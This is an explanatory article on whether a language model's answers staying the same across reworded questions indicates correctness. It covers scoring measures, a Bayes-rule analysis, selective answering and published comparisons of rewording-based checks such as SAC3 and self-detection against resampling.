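# Paraphrase stability as a sign that a language model's answer is correct

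## How asking one question in several wordings can test an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. The person asking usually has no answer key, but can put the same question to the model in several wordings and see whether the answer stays the same. Paraphrase stability is the share of reworded versions of one question to which a model gives the same answer. Measuring it takes extra queries but no access to the model's inner workings, so anyone who can send the model text can do it. Researchers agree on the procedure much more than on what the result means. Some think a stable answer is probably right, while others take stability as a sign only of consistency. They also disagree about whether a model whose answers change with the wording is still capable of giving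 the right one.

In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a model "Is 3691 a prime number?" It answered no, saying that 7 and 13 divide 3691. Neither does, and 3691 is prime. They then reworded the question three times, asking whether the number 3691 is prime, whether its only factors are itself and one, and whether only 1 and 3691 can divide it. The model answered yes each time. No rewording reproduced the original answer, so its stability was zero out of three, which gives even a user who knows nothing about primes a reason to distrust it. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to show the check working. A model can also give the same wrong answer to every rewording, and a rewording can change the meaning of the question.

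### Scoring the agreement

Before counting matching answers, the tester has to decide when two answers are the same. Comparing them character by character is too strict, because it would treat 26 and 26.00 as different. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, avoid this by converting numbers to a common format. For free text, Zhang and colleagues ask a language model whether two question-and-answer pairs mean the same thing. They include the questions because different answers can agree when the questions differ, as "no" to "Is 3691 composite?" agrees with "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?".

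In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) grade each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compare the grades rather than the answers themselves. Two different wrong dates therefore count as agreement. The method is a way to study models, but a user couldn't run it on a new question because grading requires the answer key.

In an invented example, someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened, once in the original wording and nine times in other wordings. The model answers 1912 six times, 1913 three times and 1921 once, and its answer to the original wording is 1912. Three common methods turn these answers into a number.

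- **Agreement with the original answer.** Five of the nine rewordings also drew 1912, so the score is 5/9, or 56%. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, use this measure for questions about images.
- **Share of the most common answer.** Six of all ten answers are 1912, which gives 60%.
- **Entropy over the groups.** Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. With p as the share of answers in each group, it is −Σ p ln p. Here that is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones ln 10, or about 2.30.

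Agreement with the original measures support for one particular answer, while the other two measures show how consistent the model's answers are across wordings. If the original wording had produced the lone 1921, agreement with the original would have dropped to zero and the other two numbers would have stayed the same. A user deciding whether to believe the answer on the screen therefore needs the first measure. Arana and colleagues can use entropy because they discard the single answer and take the majority answer instead.

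Entropy also reflects how the less common answers are distributed, while the most common answer's share does not. If six of ten responses agree, that share is 60% whether the other four all give the same answer or each give a different one, but the entropy is 0.67 nats in the first case and 1.23 nats in the second.

Some researchers measure agreement between pairs of answers instead. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) define consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt give the same answer, and call a question stable if its consistency is at least 0.8. They vary the prompt's format, such as the order of multiple-choice options, more than its wording. In the bridge example, 18 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so its consistency is 0.4. With ten answers, at least nine must agree to reach the 0.8 threshold.

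It is unclear how much of this refinement is useful. Arana and colleagues collected only five answers per question, and they judged the most informative distinction to be the crudest one, between full agreement and any disagreement.

### How rewording differs from resampling

A language model writes by giving every possible next word fragment a probability and then picking one. Chat services usually pick with some randomness, and raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely fragments more likely to be picked. The same question in the same words can therefore get different answers. Resampling consistency is how much the answers agree when a model is asked one unchanged wording repeatedly, with this randomness. Arana and colleagues measure it with entropy, using five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

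At temperature zero, a model picks the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. The same question should then produce the same text every time, so resampling is uninformative, and any difference between the answers to two wordings has to come from the wording. Faghih and colleagues turned off randomness in their tests of 13 models for this reason. With randomness on, a changed answer could come from the new wording or from random sampling, and separating the two takes many samples.

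In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) ran a related check. They drew 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with an irrelevant sentence in front, then measured how far apart the two sets of answers were.

Resampling measures how strongly a model favours an answer to one exact wording, while rewording tests whether the answer depends on the words. The two checks can give opposite results, as they did for 3691. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the original question unchanged, the model answered no all three times, twice with the divisors 7 and 13 and once with 7 and 19. Resampling would have missed the error because the answer stayed the same even though the stated divisors changed.

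Randomness can also cause false alarms, where the test flags a correct answer because that answer, or the answers to the rewordings, varied. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about US senators that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature zero, but at a higher temperature it gave several wrong answers.

### From a score to a decision

The usual way to use a stability score is to set a threshold, accept the answers that reach it, and flag the rest as unstable. The system might send a flagged question to a person or decline to answer it. Letting a model answer some questions and decline the rest is called selective prediction. The idea was about sixty years old when Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to modern neural networks. They treat the system as two functions, one that produces an answer and one that returns 1 to release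 that answer or 0 for "don't know".

Coverage is the share of questions that such a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) express both in terms of counts in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. With C right answers, E wrong answers and N questions in all, coverage is (C + E)/N and risk is E/(C + E).

A model normally has to give up coverage to lower risk. An image classifier trained by Geifman and El-Yaniv mislabelled about 6.5% of the pictures in a standard test when it had to label them all. When it could decline, it labelled 79% of them with an error rate of 0.9%. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

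A system that answers only its three easiest questions can have a risk of zero, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing methods by their risk at the same coverage.

Flag precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and flag recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on when language models should decline to answer, includes close counterparts called abstention precision and abstention recall.

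### The basic formula

For a yes-or-no check, where each answer either counts as stable or gets a flag, three quantities fix all of these numbers. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original wordings. Let s_R be the chance that a right answer is stable, and s_W the chance that a wrong answer is stable. A fraction a·s_R of all questions then gets an answer that is right and stable, and a fraction (1 − a)·s_W gets one that is wrong and stable. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the accuracy of the stable answers:

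a·s_R / (a·s_R + (1 − a)·s_W)

The denominator is the coverage. Flag recall is 1 − s_W, since the check misses exactly those wrong answers that stay the same.

In a hypothetical case, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right. A right answer has a 90% chance of staying the same when the question is reworded, and a wrong answer has a 40% chance.

| | Stable | Flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
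| Right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 80%. Of the 800 stable answers, 720 are right, so risk is 10%, half of the 20% without the check. Of the 200 flagged answers, 120 are wrong and 80 are right, so flag precision is 60%. Flag recall is also 60%, because 120 of the 200 wrong answers were flagged. The other 80 wrong answers are stable errors, which stayed the same under every rewording tried.

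The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. Learning that the answer is stable multiplies those odds by s_R/s_W, here 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which raises them to 9 to 1. If right and wrong answers were equally stable, the ratio would be 1 and stability would provide no information about correctness, even if every answer were perfectly stable.

The formula is Bayes' rule and assumes nothing about language models, but people can dispute the values of s_R and s_W for a given model and kind of question. The check can be run on a new question without knowing the answer, but measuring s_R and s_W, and therefore how informative the check is, requires a set of questions with known answers.

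The results also depend on the model's accuracy. If s_R and s_W stay the same but accuracy falls to 0.5, flag precision rises from 60% to 86% because more of the answers are wrong. The accuracy of stable answers falls to 69%, and flag recall stays at 60%.

### Measures that need no threshold

All the figures so far are for one threshold and would change with another. Researchers who want to compare scores without choosing a threshold mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so chance is 50%. Terven and colleagues count ties as half, which matters a good deal for paraphrase stability because a few rewordings allow only a few different scores, making ties likely.

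In the invented case, if one wrong and one right answer are picked at random, there is a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance that the wrong one is flagged and the right one is not. There is a 42% chance of a tie, with both flagged or both stable. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 54% + 21% = 75%, regardless of the model's accuracy.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average flag precision over all levels of recall. Its chance level is the share of answers that are wrong, so the same PR-AUC can be good on one set of questions and poor on another. Wu and colleagues report that a standard paraphrase check, averaged over 16 models, had an AUROC of 77.8% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 77.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its average PR-AUC for finding wrong answers was 45.3% on HumanEval and 90.6% on SimpleQA.

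The check ranked answers about equally well on both. But none of the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested got even 40% of SimpleQA's questions right. When most answers are wrong, even a check that flags answers as wrong at random has high precision, so a PR-AUC is nearly impossible to interpret without its chance level.

### Where the idea came from

Before chatbots, software testers already faced a version of this problem when they had to test a program without knowing what its output should be. One solution, metamorphic testing, is to change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language software in a testing method called CheckList. Its invariance test changes something in the input that shouldn't affect the output and checks that the output stays the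 same.

In one invariance test, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in messages to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada, which should not affect whether a message counts as positive or negative. Google's commercial system failed in 20.8% of cases. Like the paraphrase check, this test needs no correct labels. The researchers were looking for bugs in a system, though, not deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

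In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models give the same answer when a factual query is reworded. Models of the time, such as Google's BERT, filled in blanks, so the researchers wrote 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should both be completed with the same television network. BERT-large, one of the stronger models, gave the same word for 61.1% of pairs of rewordings and was right 48.1% of the time.

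"Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models" reports consistency and correctness separately, and several of its results show why. A dummy system that always named the most common answer for each kind of fact was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that the paper prints. One version of a smaller BERT was trained only to give matching answers, without the usual language training. Its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, while its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

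In every off-the-shelf model, though, consistency and accuracy correlated strongly across the different kinds of fact. BERT-large's answers agreed in 65.2% of pairs on facts that it got right under at least one pattern, compared with 48.1% on facts that it never got right.

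## The view that a stable answer is probably right

People who treat stability as a sign of correctness reason that a model that has learned who wrote a song should name the writer however the question is phrased. A model that hasn't learned it will usually name somebody anyway, and the name is likely to depend on the phrasing. So an answer that stays the same when the question is reworded was probably learned rather than guessed.

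In *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (2023), Zhao, Yan and colleagues make this argument and give an example of such a guess. When they asked ChatGPT who had written the lyrics to "Kadam Kadam Badhaye Ja", an Indian patriotic song, it named Ravi Shankar Sharma. When they asked who the song's lyricist was, it named Pyarelal Santoshi. The lyricist was Vanshidhar Shukla.

In the basic formula, this view predicts a high s_R, the chance that a right answer is stable, and a much lower s_W, the same chance for a wrong answer. s_W can be above zero, and Zhao and colleagues list consistent wrong answers among the limitations of their method. They also found that the questions ChatGPT got wrong returned fewer Google results than the ones it got right, about 7.5 million against 10.9 million, which suggests that its errors come from limited knowledge. That fits the argument, though it doesn't show that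 the errors change with the wording.

On this view, rewording also catches errors that resampling misses. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls wrong answers "ghosts" if they repeat when a model answers the same question several times, and "flickering" if they vary. Resampling can catch only the flickering ones. The false answer about 3691 was a ghost, and so was ChatGPT's answer to "Is pi smaller than 3.2?", which Zhang and colleagues report was wrong every time. Rewording should change such an answer if the error depends on the question's particular wording, but will miss it otherwise. The case for using rewordings is therefore stronger the more repeated errors depend on the wording.

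### A mathematical account

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, explain how rewording could measure a model's confidence. Take a question with two candidate answers, A and B, and let d be the model's internal score for A minus its score for B. The probability that the model assigns to A is then

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With randomness turned off, the model answers A whenever d is above zero, so a single answer doesn't show whether d is large or small. Suppose each rewording shifts d by a random amount ε, so that the model answers A when d + ε is above zero. If ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails, with mean 0 and scale 1, the model answers A with probability exactly σ(d). The share of rewordings that produce A then estimates the probability the model assigned to A, which many commercial services don't disclose. The researchers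 measured the shifts for one small model, Mistral-7B, and found them approximately logistic.

On this account stability measures confidence, so a stable answer is probably right only if the model tends to be confident when it is right. Rewording also has no obvious advantage over resampling, because sampling the original wording at temperature 1 estimates σ(d) as well. If rewordings cause larger shifts, with scale s, the share becomes σ(d/s), which makes every answer look less certain but leaves the questions in the same order. Since AUROC depends only on that order, the two methods would have the same AUROC with unlimited queries.

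Ten queries with the same wording might not show that a model is more confident in one answer than in another. Suppose it assigns 99% to its answer on one question and 99.9% on another. Ten samples will all agree 90% of the time on the first question and 99% of the time on the second, so both answers will usually look perfectly stable. If rewordings have a scale of 3, the chance of getting the same answer falls to 82% and 91% per rewording. Ten rewordings will then all agree 14% and 39% of the time, which makes the difference between the questions easier to detect.

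In this account, d refers to the average of all the rewordings, and the user's wording may lie far from that average. When it does, no amount of resampling that wording would help. This seems to have happened with 3691, where more samples of the original would only have measured the model's confidence in its answer to one unlucky phrasing.

### How SAC3 scores an answer

Zhang and colleagues built SAC3, short for semantic-aware cross-check consistency, around this kind of error. It works in four steps.

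1. The model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any that it judges to have a different meaning.
2. It answers each rewording once.
3. A language model compares each new question-and-answer pair with the original pair. A match counts as 0 and a mismatch as 1.
4. The average of these numbers is the score, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for none. Where the researchers needed a yes-or-no decision, they set the threshold at 0.5.

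By this scoring, the wrong answer about 3691 gets a 1 from its three rewordings and a 0 from resampling.

SAC3 can also use a second model, which answers the original question and the rewordings. Its disagreements with the original answer add to the score, with a weight the user can change. For 3691, the second model answered yes to all four wordings.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether new wording helps by comparing SAC3, without the second model, against ten answers to the original wording, sampled at temperature 1. Both methods used GPT-3.5, the same number of answers and the same way of comparing them, so this is a cleaner test than most later ones. The figures are AUROC.

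| Question set | Rewording | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 99.4% | 65.9% |
| US senators | 99.7% | 56.1% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 81.3% | 74.2% |
| NQ-open (general factual questions) | 77.2% | 70.5% |

Rewording gave better results on all four sets, and on the last two it did so with GPT-4 as well. The researchers tried two to ten rewordings, saw little gain beyond five, and suggest using two to four in practice.

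The second model helped less reliably. When Guanaco-33b answered the questions in place of GPT-3.5, the AUROC rose to 88.0% on HotpotQA but fell to 72.7% on NQ-open. The 13.8-point gain on HotpotQA reported in the paper's introduction includes the effect of the second model. Rewording alone accounts for 7.1 points.

### What the prime and senator results measure

An AUROC above 99% is unusually high for a method that has no access to the right answers, and the design of the two question sets explains much of it. The right answer is always yes in the prime set, because every number in it is prime, and always no in the senator set, which asks whether a given state ever had a US senator who attended a given college. The researchers also wrote the answers to be tested, half of them right and half wrong, instead of using ones GPT-3.5 had given, and checked whether GPT-3.5's replies to the rewordings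 agreed with them.

A program that says yes to every question about primes and no to every question about senators would contradict all the wrong answers and agree with all the right ones. Its AUROC would be 100% on both sets, although it has no information about any number or senator. GPT-3.5's results could reflect knowledge or a leaning toward one answer for each type of question, and these sets can't distinguish the two. Adding composite numbers would make it possible to distinguish them. If half the numbers were composite, the program that always says yes would contradict right and wrong answers equally often, and its AUROC would fall to 50%.

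A general habit of agreeing can't explain both results, because GPT-3.5 tended to answer yes on one set and no on the other. But this tendency could depend on the type of question. "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" spells out what a prime is and may prompt a yes. In a senator example from Zhang and colleagues, the answer under test claimed that a North Dakota senator had attended MIT. GPT-3.5 answered one rewording by saying that it had no access to current information and wasn't aware of any such senator, which SAC3 counted as a contradiction. A model that gives this disclaimer whenever it has no answer will do very well on questions where the correct answer is always no.

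The experiment still shows that the wording mattered. In a version with only wrong answers, resampling flagged 48.2% of them on primes and 29.6% on senators, while rewording flagged 93.2% and 97.0%. GPT-3.5 often repeated the false answer when the wording stayed the same and stopped giving it when the wording changed, as the view predicts. These results don't show whether it stopped because the model had information that contradicted the answer.

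HotpotQA and NQ-open provide better evidence. In these sets, GPT-3.5 wrote its own answers, the right answers varied, and people marked each answer by hand. Each set had only about 250 examples. If right and wrong answers were equally common, an AUROC near 80% would have a standard error of roughly three points. The gain of about seven points in both sets is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger. The 77% on NQ-open has held up, since Wu and colleagues got almost the same average with a standard paraphrase check on SimpleQA.

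### Self-detection

Zhao and colleagues developed a similar check, called self-detection, at about the same time. The model writes ten rewordings of the question and answers them with randomness turned off. The method then groups the answers by comparing each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. An answer joins a group if the model labels the two as the same, and starts a new group if it matches none.

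Grouping the answers also introduces errors. When the researchers checked groups of answers to factual questions by hand, precision was 89% for ChatGPT and 81% for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. An answer in the wrong group can make a stable answer look unstable, or the reverse.

The groups yield two of the measures described earlier, agreement with the original answer and entropy. Self-detection adds a third, the atypicality of the question, on the reasoning that a model handles unfamiliar phrasing less well. Atypicality is −log P(q), where P(q) is the probability that the model assigns to the text of the question. Longer questions have a lower probability because they contain more words, so the method also uses a version divided by length. OpenAI's models didn't provide the necessary probabilities, so the ChatGPT version of the check leaves atypicality out.

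A classifier called XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, then learns how to weigh the measures. For most of the question sets, this took 500 questions for training and 500 for tuning, all with known answers. Once trained, the classifier can assess answers to new questions of the same kind without an answer key. Adding the measures with equal weights worked nearly as well in most cases.

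Zhao and colleagues report PR-AUC on six sets of questions. The figures below are for ChatGPT, in percent, and are listed with what the researchers changed to produce each "rewording". Resampling means generating ten answers to one wording at a temperature of 0.7. SelfCheckGPT, a well-known detector, also uses repeated answers to one wording but compares them differently.

| Question set | What changed | Chance | Resampling | SelfCheckGPT | Self-detection |
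|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | order of options | 10.8 | 14.2 | 23.6 | 40.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | order of options | 22.5 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 40.2 |
| GSM8K | people's names | 11.8 | 52.7 | 21.1 | 56.3 |
| SVAMP | people's names | 17.9 | 30.5 | 25.7 | 28.2 |
| FaVIQ | wording | 46.0 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 59.7 |
| ComQA | wording | 27.1 | 31.8 | 39.6 | 42.9 |

Self-detection did best on every dataset except SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic problems, where plain resampling beat it. The pattern was the same with GPT-4. However, the researchers reworded questions only in FaVIQ and ComQA. They shuffled the options in the multiple-choice sets and replaced people's names in the arithmetic sets. Self-detection beat the next-best method by 2.6 points on FaVIQ, which had 200 test questions, and by 3.3 points on ComQA.

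The largest gain, 17 points on ARC, therefore comes from shuffling options. Shuffling can expose a model that picks an option partly by its position, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to wording. ChatGPT also got only about 10% of ARC questions wrong, or about 20 of the 200 test questions, so ranking a few of those errors higher or lower would noticeably change the PR-AUC.

The results on Llama 2 are less favourable. Resampling beat self-detection by 59.2% to 39.8% on FaVIQ and by 65.3% to 52.4% on ComQA. The chance level should match the share of wrong answers, but for Llama 2 it is closer to the share of right answers on five of the six datasets, so these figures may describe how well the scores find right answers rather than wrong ones.

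In a further test, Zhao and colleagues also added atypicality to resampling, so the main remaining difference was whether the question was reworded or repeated. Rewording scored higher on all six sets with Vicuna-13B, another open model, but on only two of six with Llama 2. Most of the margins were under five points. With Llama 2, adding atypicality to resampling lowered its FaVIQ score from 59.2% to 40.2%, which is odd because extra information should rarely hurt that much.

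SAC3 and self-detection both use rewordings produced by a language model or a simple rule. Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, had people paraphrase factual questions instead. They combined consistency across these paraphrases with other measures that earlier researchers had linked to accuracy, and used the combination to predict, without a reference answer, how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. On five models, it predicted significantly better than the baselines. This result supports the view with more carefully made rewordings, but it doesn't show that stability alone predicts correctness, because the prediction also used the other measures.

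### Rewording against resampling in later tests

Later comparisons are much less favourable to rewording than the original SAC3 results. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) ran SAC3 on two newer small models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared its PR-AUC with that of a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a language model to judge whether each resampled answer supports the original.

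| Question set | Model | SAC3 | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open | Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| NQ-open | Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| WebQA | Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| WebQA | Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

SAC3 beat SelfCheckGPT in one of six comparisons. SAC3 used only five rewordings while SelfCheckGPT used twenty samples, but the comparison wasn't obviously unfair in computing time. On NQ-open, SAC3 took 15 seconds per question with Llama and 29 with Qwen, while SelfCheckGPT took 13 and 12.

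In this test, Gupta and colleagues generated the answers being checked at temperature 1, so some of the errors will have been unlucky draws, which resampling is good at catching. The methods also differed in how they compared answers. A second version of SelfCheckGPT, which uses the same number of samples but compares them through multiple-choice questions, scored only 0.58 on NQ-open with Llama, about the same as SAC3. Changing the comparison moved the score by 18 points, even though the wording of the question stayed the same.

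Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) report the same thing in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*. Their system, FINCH-ZK, checks each sentence of an answer against ten other answers, which four models write in response to seven versions of the prompt. Some versions reword the question, while others expand it, break it into parts or ask for step-by-step reasoning. They tested the system on 847 ChatGPT answers that people had marked for errors sentence by sentence.

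For whole answers, FINCH-ZK had a flag precision of 83.8% and a flag recall of 53.2%, compared with 73.7% and 53.5% for SelfCheckGPT. F1, an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low, was 65.1% for FINCH-ZK and 62.0% for SelfCheckGPT.

Goel and colleagues then removed the extra models and kept the varied prompts, with Claude 4 Sonnet writing all ten answers. F1 fell to 62.0%, the same as SelfCheckGPT achieved with repeated answers from the same model to an unchanged prompt. Varied prompts gave slightly higher precision but slightly lower recall, with no overall gain for whole answers. Replacing the model that compares the answers had a far bigger effect, raising F1 from 65.1% to 76.3%. These results are limited as evidence about paraphrase stability because ChatGPT wrote the answers under test and Claude wrote the answers used to check them. The experiment therefore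 measures agreement between models rather than the consistency of one model's answers.

Yang, Chen and Pitas tested three small open models, one at a time, on three sets of multiple-choice questions and got mixed results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B's AUROC was 60.5% with temperature sampling and 84.6% when they replaced words in the question with synonyms. For Llama-2-13B, the same change lowered the AUROC from 76.6% to 72.1%, but making the question longer and more detailed instead raised it to 78.4%.

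Mistral's large gain in AUROC came with a drop in accuracy, from 74.2% to 61.9%, when the researchers replaced its original answer with the most common answer across the rewordings. SAC3 instead keeps the original answer and checks whether to trust it. Llama-2-13B, which gained little or nothing in AUROC, lost only about two and a half points of accuracy. The rewording must therefore have caused many of Mistral's errors, and these ought to be easy to detect, because rewording that makes the most common answer wrong also makes the individual answers disagree.

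The Brier score is less prone to this distortion because it penalises wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence. The best of four rewording rules had a better Brier score than temperature sampling in only three of nine combinations of model and question set. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern in general terms, that disagreement between answers to paraphrased prompts mixes noise from the prompts with the model's own uncertainty.

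These experiments support a weaker claim than the one SAC3 popularized. Rewording a question exposes some errors that repeating it misses, and in the cleanest comparison on realistic questions, it raised AUROC by about seven points. But that advantage has disappeared or reversed with other models and scoring methods. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) likewise conclude that consistency checks depend heavily on how varied the prompts are and how the answers are sampled.

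### Rewording the answer instead

A related approach rewords the answer instead of the question. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, MetaQA, which borrows directly from metamorphic testing. If a model answers that baseball is the most popular sport in Japan, MetaQA has it write several statements with the same meaning and several that deny it. The model then judges each statement separately, without being shown what it said before. It should accept the restatements and reject the denials. Each failure scores 1 and each "not sure" scores 0.5, and MetaQA flags the answer if the average score is at least 0.5.

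The denials protect against the weakness in the prime and senator sets. A model that says yes to everything would accept both the restatements and the denials. With equal numbers of each, every answer would score exactly 0.5, so the scores would be no help in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

On 1,582 questions from three sets, MetaQA beat SelfCheckGPT with all four models tested. With GPT-4o, the strongest of them, 69.9% of the answers MetaQA flagged were wrong on average, compared with 62.5% for SelfCheckGPT. That is well above chance, since only 17% to 28% of GPT-4o's answers were wrong, depending on the set. MetaQA caught an average of 50.4% of the wrong answers and missed the rest, while SelfCheckGPT caught 30.6%.

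The size of the advantage over resampling is harder to judge. The paper reports using a temperature of 0.1 for all models in all experiments, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. In the paper's example, a legal question, resampling mostly repeated the false answer and gave it a suspicion score of only 0.1, while MetaQA gave it the maximum of 1. A higher temperature would have made the resampled answers more varied. The comparison also can't settle the dispute about rewording questions, because judging a finished statement is a different task from producing an answer.

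### The cost of the extra answers

Rewording is usually more expensive than resampling for the same number of answers, because a person or model has to write and check the rewordings. Zhao and colleagues estimate that self-detection on factual questions costs $0.004 per question with ChatGPT and $0.092 with GPT-4, twice the cost of resampling in both cases. Goel and colleagues estimate that checking an answer costs 36 times as much as generating it with FINCH-ZK, and 29 times as much with SelfCheckGPT. They can reduce the FINCH-ZK figure to about 8 times by using three samples and checking all the sentences at once.

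Newer detectors avoid repeated questioning. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on answers from seven language models to estimate whether an answer is correct. It reads each answer once, and it reached an AUROC of 86.2% on new answers from the same seven models. SAC3 scored lower on HotpotQA and NQ-open with GPT-3.5 and no second model, but the two methods were tested on different questions, so these scores can't show which is better. Training Pinocchio takes many marked answers, while the basic paraphrase check can start with none. But Pinocchio also worked on thirteen models outside its training, so a user of a new model may not need to collect marked answers either.

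## Turning stability into a confidence score or a refusal to answer

A user willing to reject some of the model's answers has to decide how much agreement across paraphrases to require. The risk-coverage curve shows the share of questions that would still be answered at each threshold, and the error rate among those answers.

### Drawing the curve

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and then answers five rewordings of each. The tester groups the original answers by how many of the five new answers match, then builds up a set of answers one group at a time, starting with those that all five match.

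| Rewordings that agree | Answers | Right | Coverage so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 475 (95%) | 50% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 150 | 125 (83%) | 65% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 75% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 85% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 93% | 16.7% |
| 0 | 70 | 25 (36%) | 100% | 20.0% |

The last two columns give the points on the curve. A user who accepts a risk of 10% would release every answer that the model gives to at least three rewordings, and would get answers to 75% of the questions.

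Five rewordings give only six possible scores, so the curve has six points. No threshold brings the risk below 5%, because 25 of the 500 answers that stayed the same across all five rewordings were wrong. Extra rewordings would catch some of these errors, but not those that don't depend on the wording. To reduce the risk further, the user needs a second score to rank the 500 answers tied for the top score.

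### Selective answering on questions about images

Khan and Fu use the model's own confidence as that second score. They tested models that answer questions about pictures, and their check has four steps.

1. The model under test answers a question about an image.
2. A separate question generator gets the image and that answer, but not the original question. It writes a new question that ought to have the same answer.
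3. The model under test answers the new question.
4. After up to five such questions, the share of answers that match the original is the score.

The generator's outputs were often not true paraphrases, but the score was still informative. The generator had only about 200 million parameters, yet the check picked out risky questions for BLIP-2, which has 11 billion. Most of the results are for two smaller models, BLIP and ALBEF.

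The researchers used three sets of questions. VQAv2 has ordinary questions of the kind the models had trained on. OK-VQA has questions that need outside knowledge, so they fall outside the models' training. AdVQA has adversarial questions, which people wrote to try to make strong models fail.

Khan and Fu show accuracy at each level of agreement only as a graph, but the tables in their supplement let us determine it to within a few percentage points. The lowest risk at which the model can answer every question in a group is that group's error rate. For BLIP, this gives the following accuracies.

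| Rewordings that agree | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number (all answers) | 84% | 48% | 43% |
| At least 1 | 87–88% | below 55% | 45–50% |
| At least 2 | 89–90% | below 55% | 45–50% |
| At least 3 | 90–91% | 55–60% | 45–50% |
| At least 4 | 90–91% | 55–60% | 45–50% |
| All 5 | 91–92% | 55–60% | 45–50% |

Stable answers were more accurate on all three datasets, but the effect was modest. Full agreement across rewordings multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.0 to 2.2 on VQAv2, 1.3 to 1.6 on OK-VQA and 1.1 to 1.3 on AdVQA. Most of the gain on VQAv2 came from dropping answers that fewer than two rewordings supported. On AdVQA, at least half of the answers with full agreement were wrong.

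The risk-coverage results come from ranking the answers within each group by BLIP's confidence. The figures below are the share of each group that BLIP could answer without exceeding the stated risk.

| Question set | Risk allowed | All answers | At least 2 agree | All 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 5% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| OK-VQA | 20% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| AdVQA | 40% | 51% | 61% | 53% |

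The 25% and 44% in the OK-VQA row are shares of different groups. Ranking all answers by confidence alone releases 25% of the whole set. The 44% is a share of the fully stable group, which held about 40% of the questions, so the answers released from it make up only about 18% of the whole set at the same risk. A looser filter that drops only the answers no rewording reproduced does about as well as confidence alone. It leaves roughly 88% of the set, and 30% of those answers are released, which is 26% of the whole set.

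Stability does worse when used without confidence. If BLIP released every fully stable answer on OK-VQA, it would cover about 40% of the questions at a risk of 40% to 45%. Using its confidence scores alone gives the same coverage at a risk of 30%. On this evidence, anyone who can see a model's confidence should start with it. But Khan and Fu show that the two scores rank answers differently, since many fully stable answers had low confidence. A good way of combining them might therefore beat either one. The reason to use stability by itself is that many commercial services don't reveal confidence.

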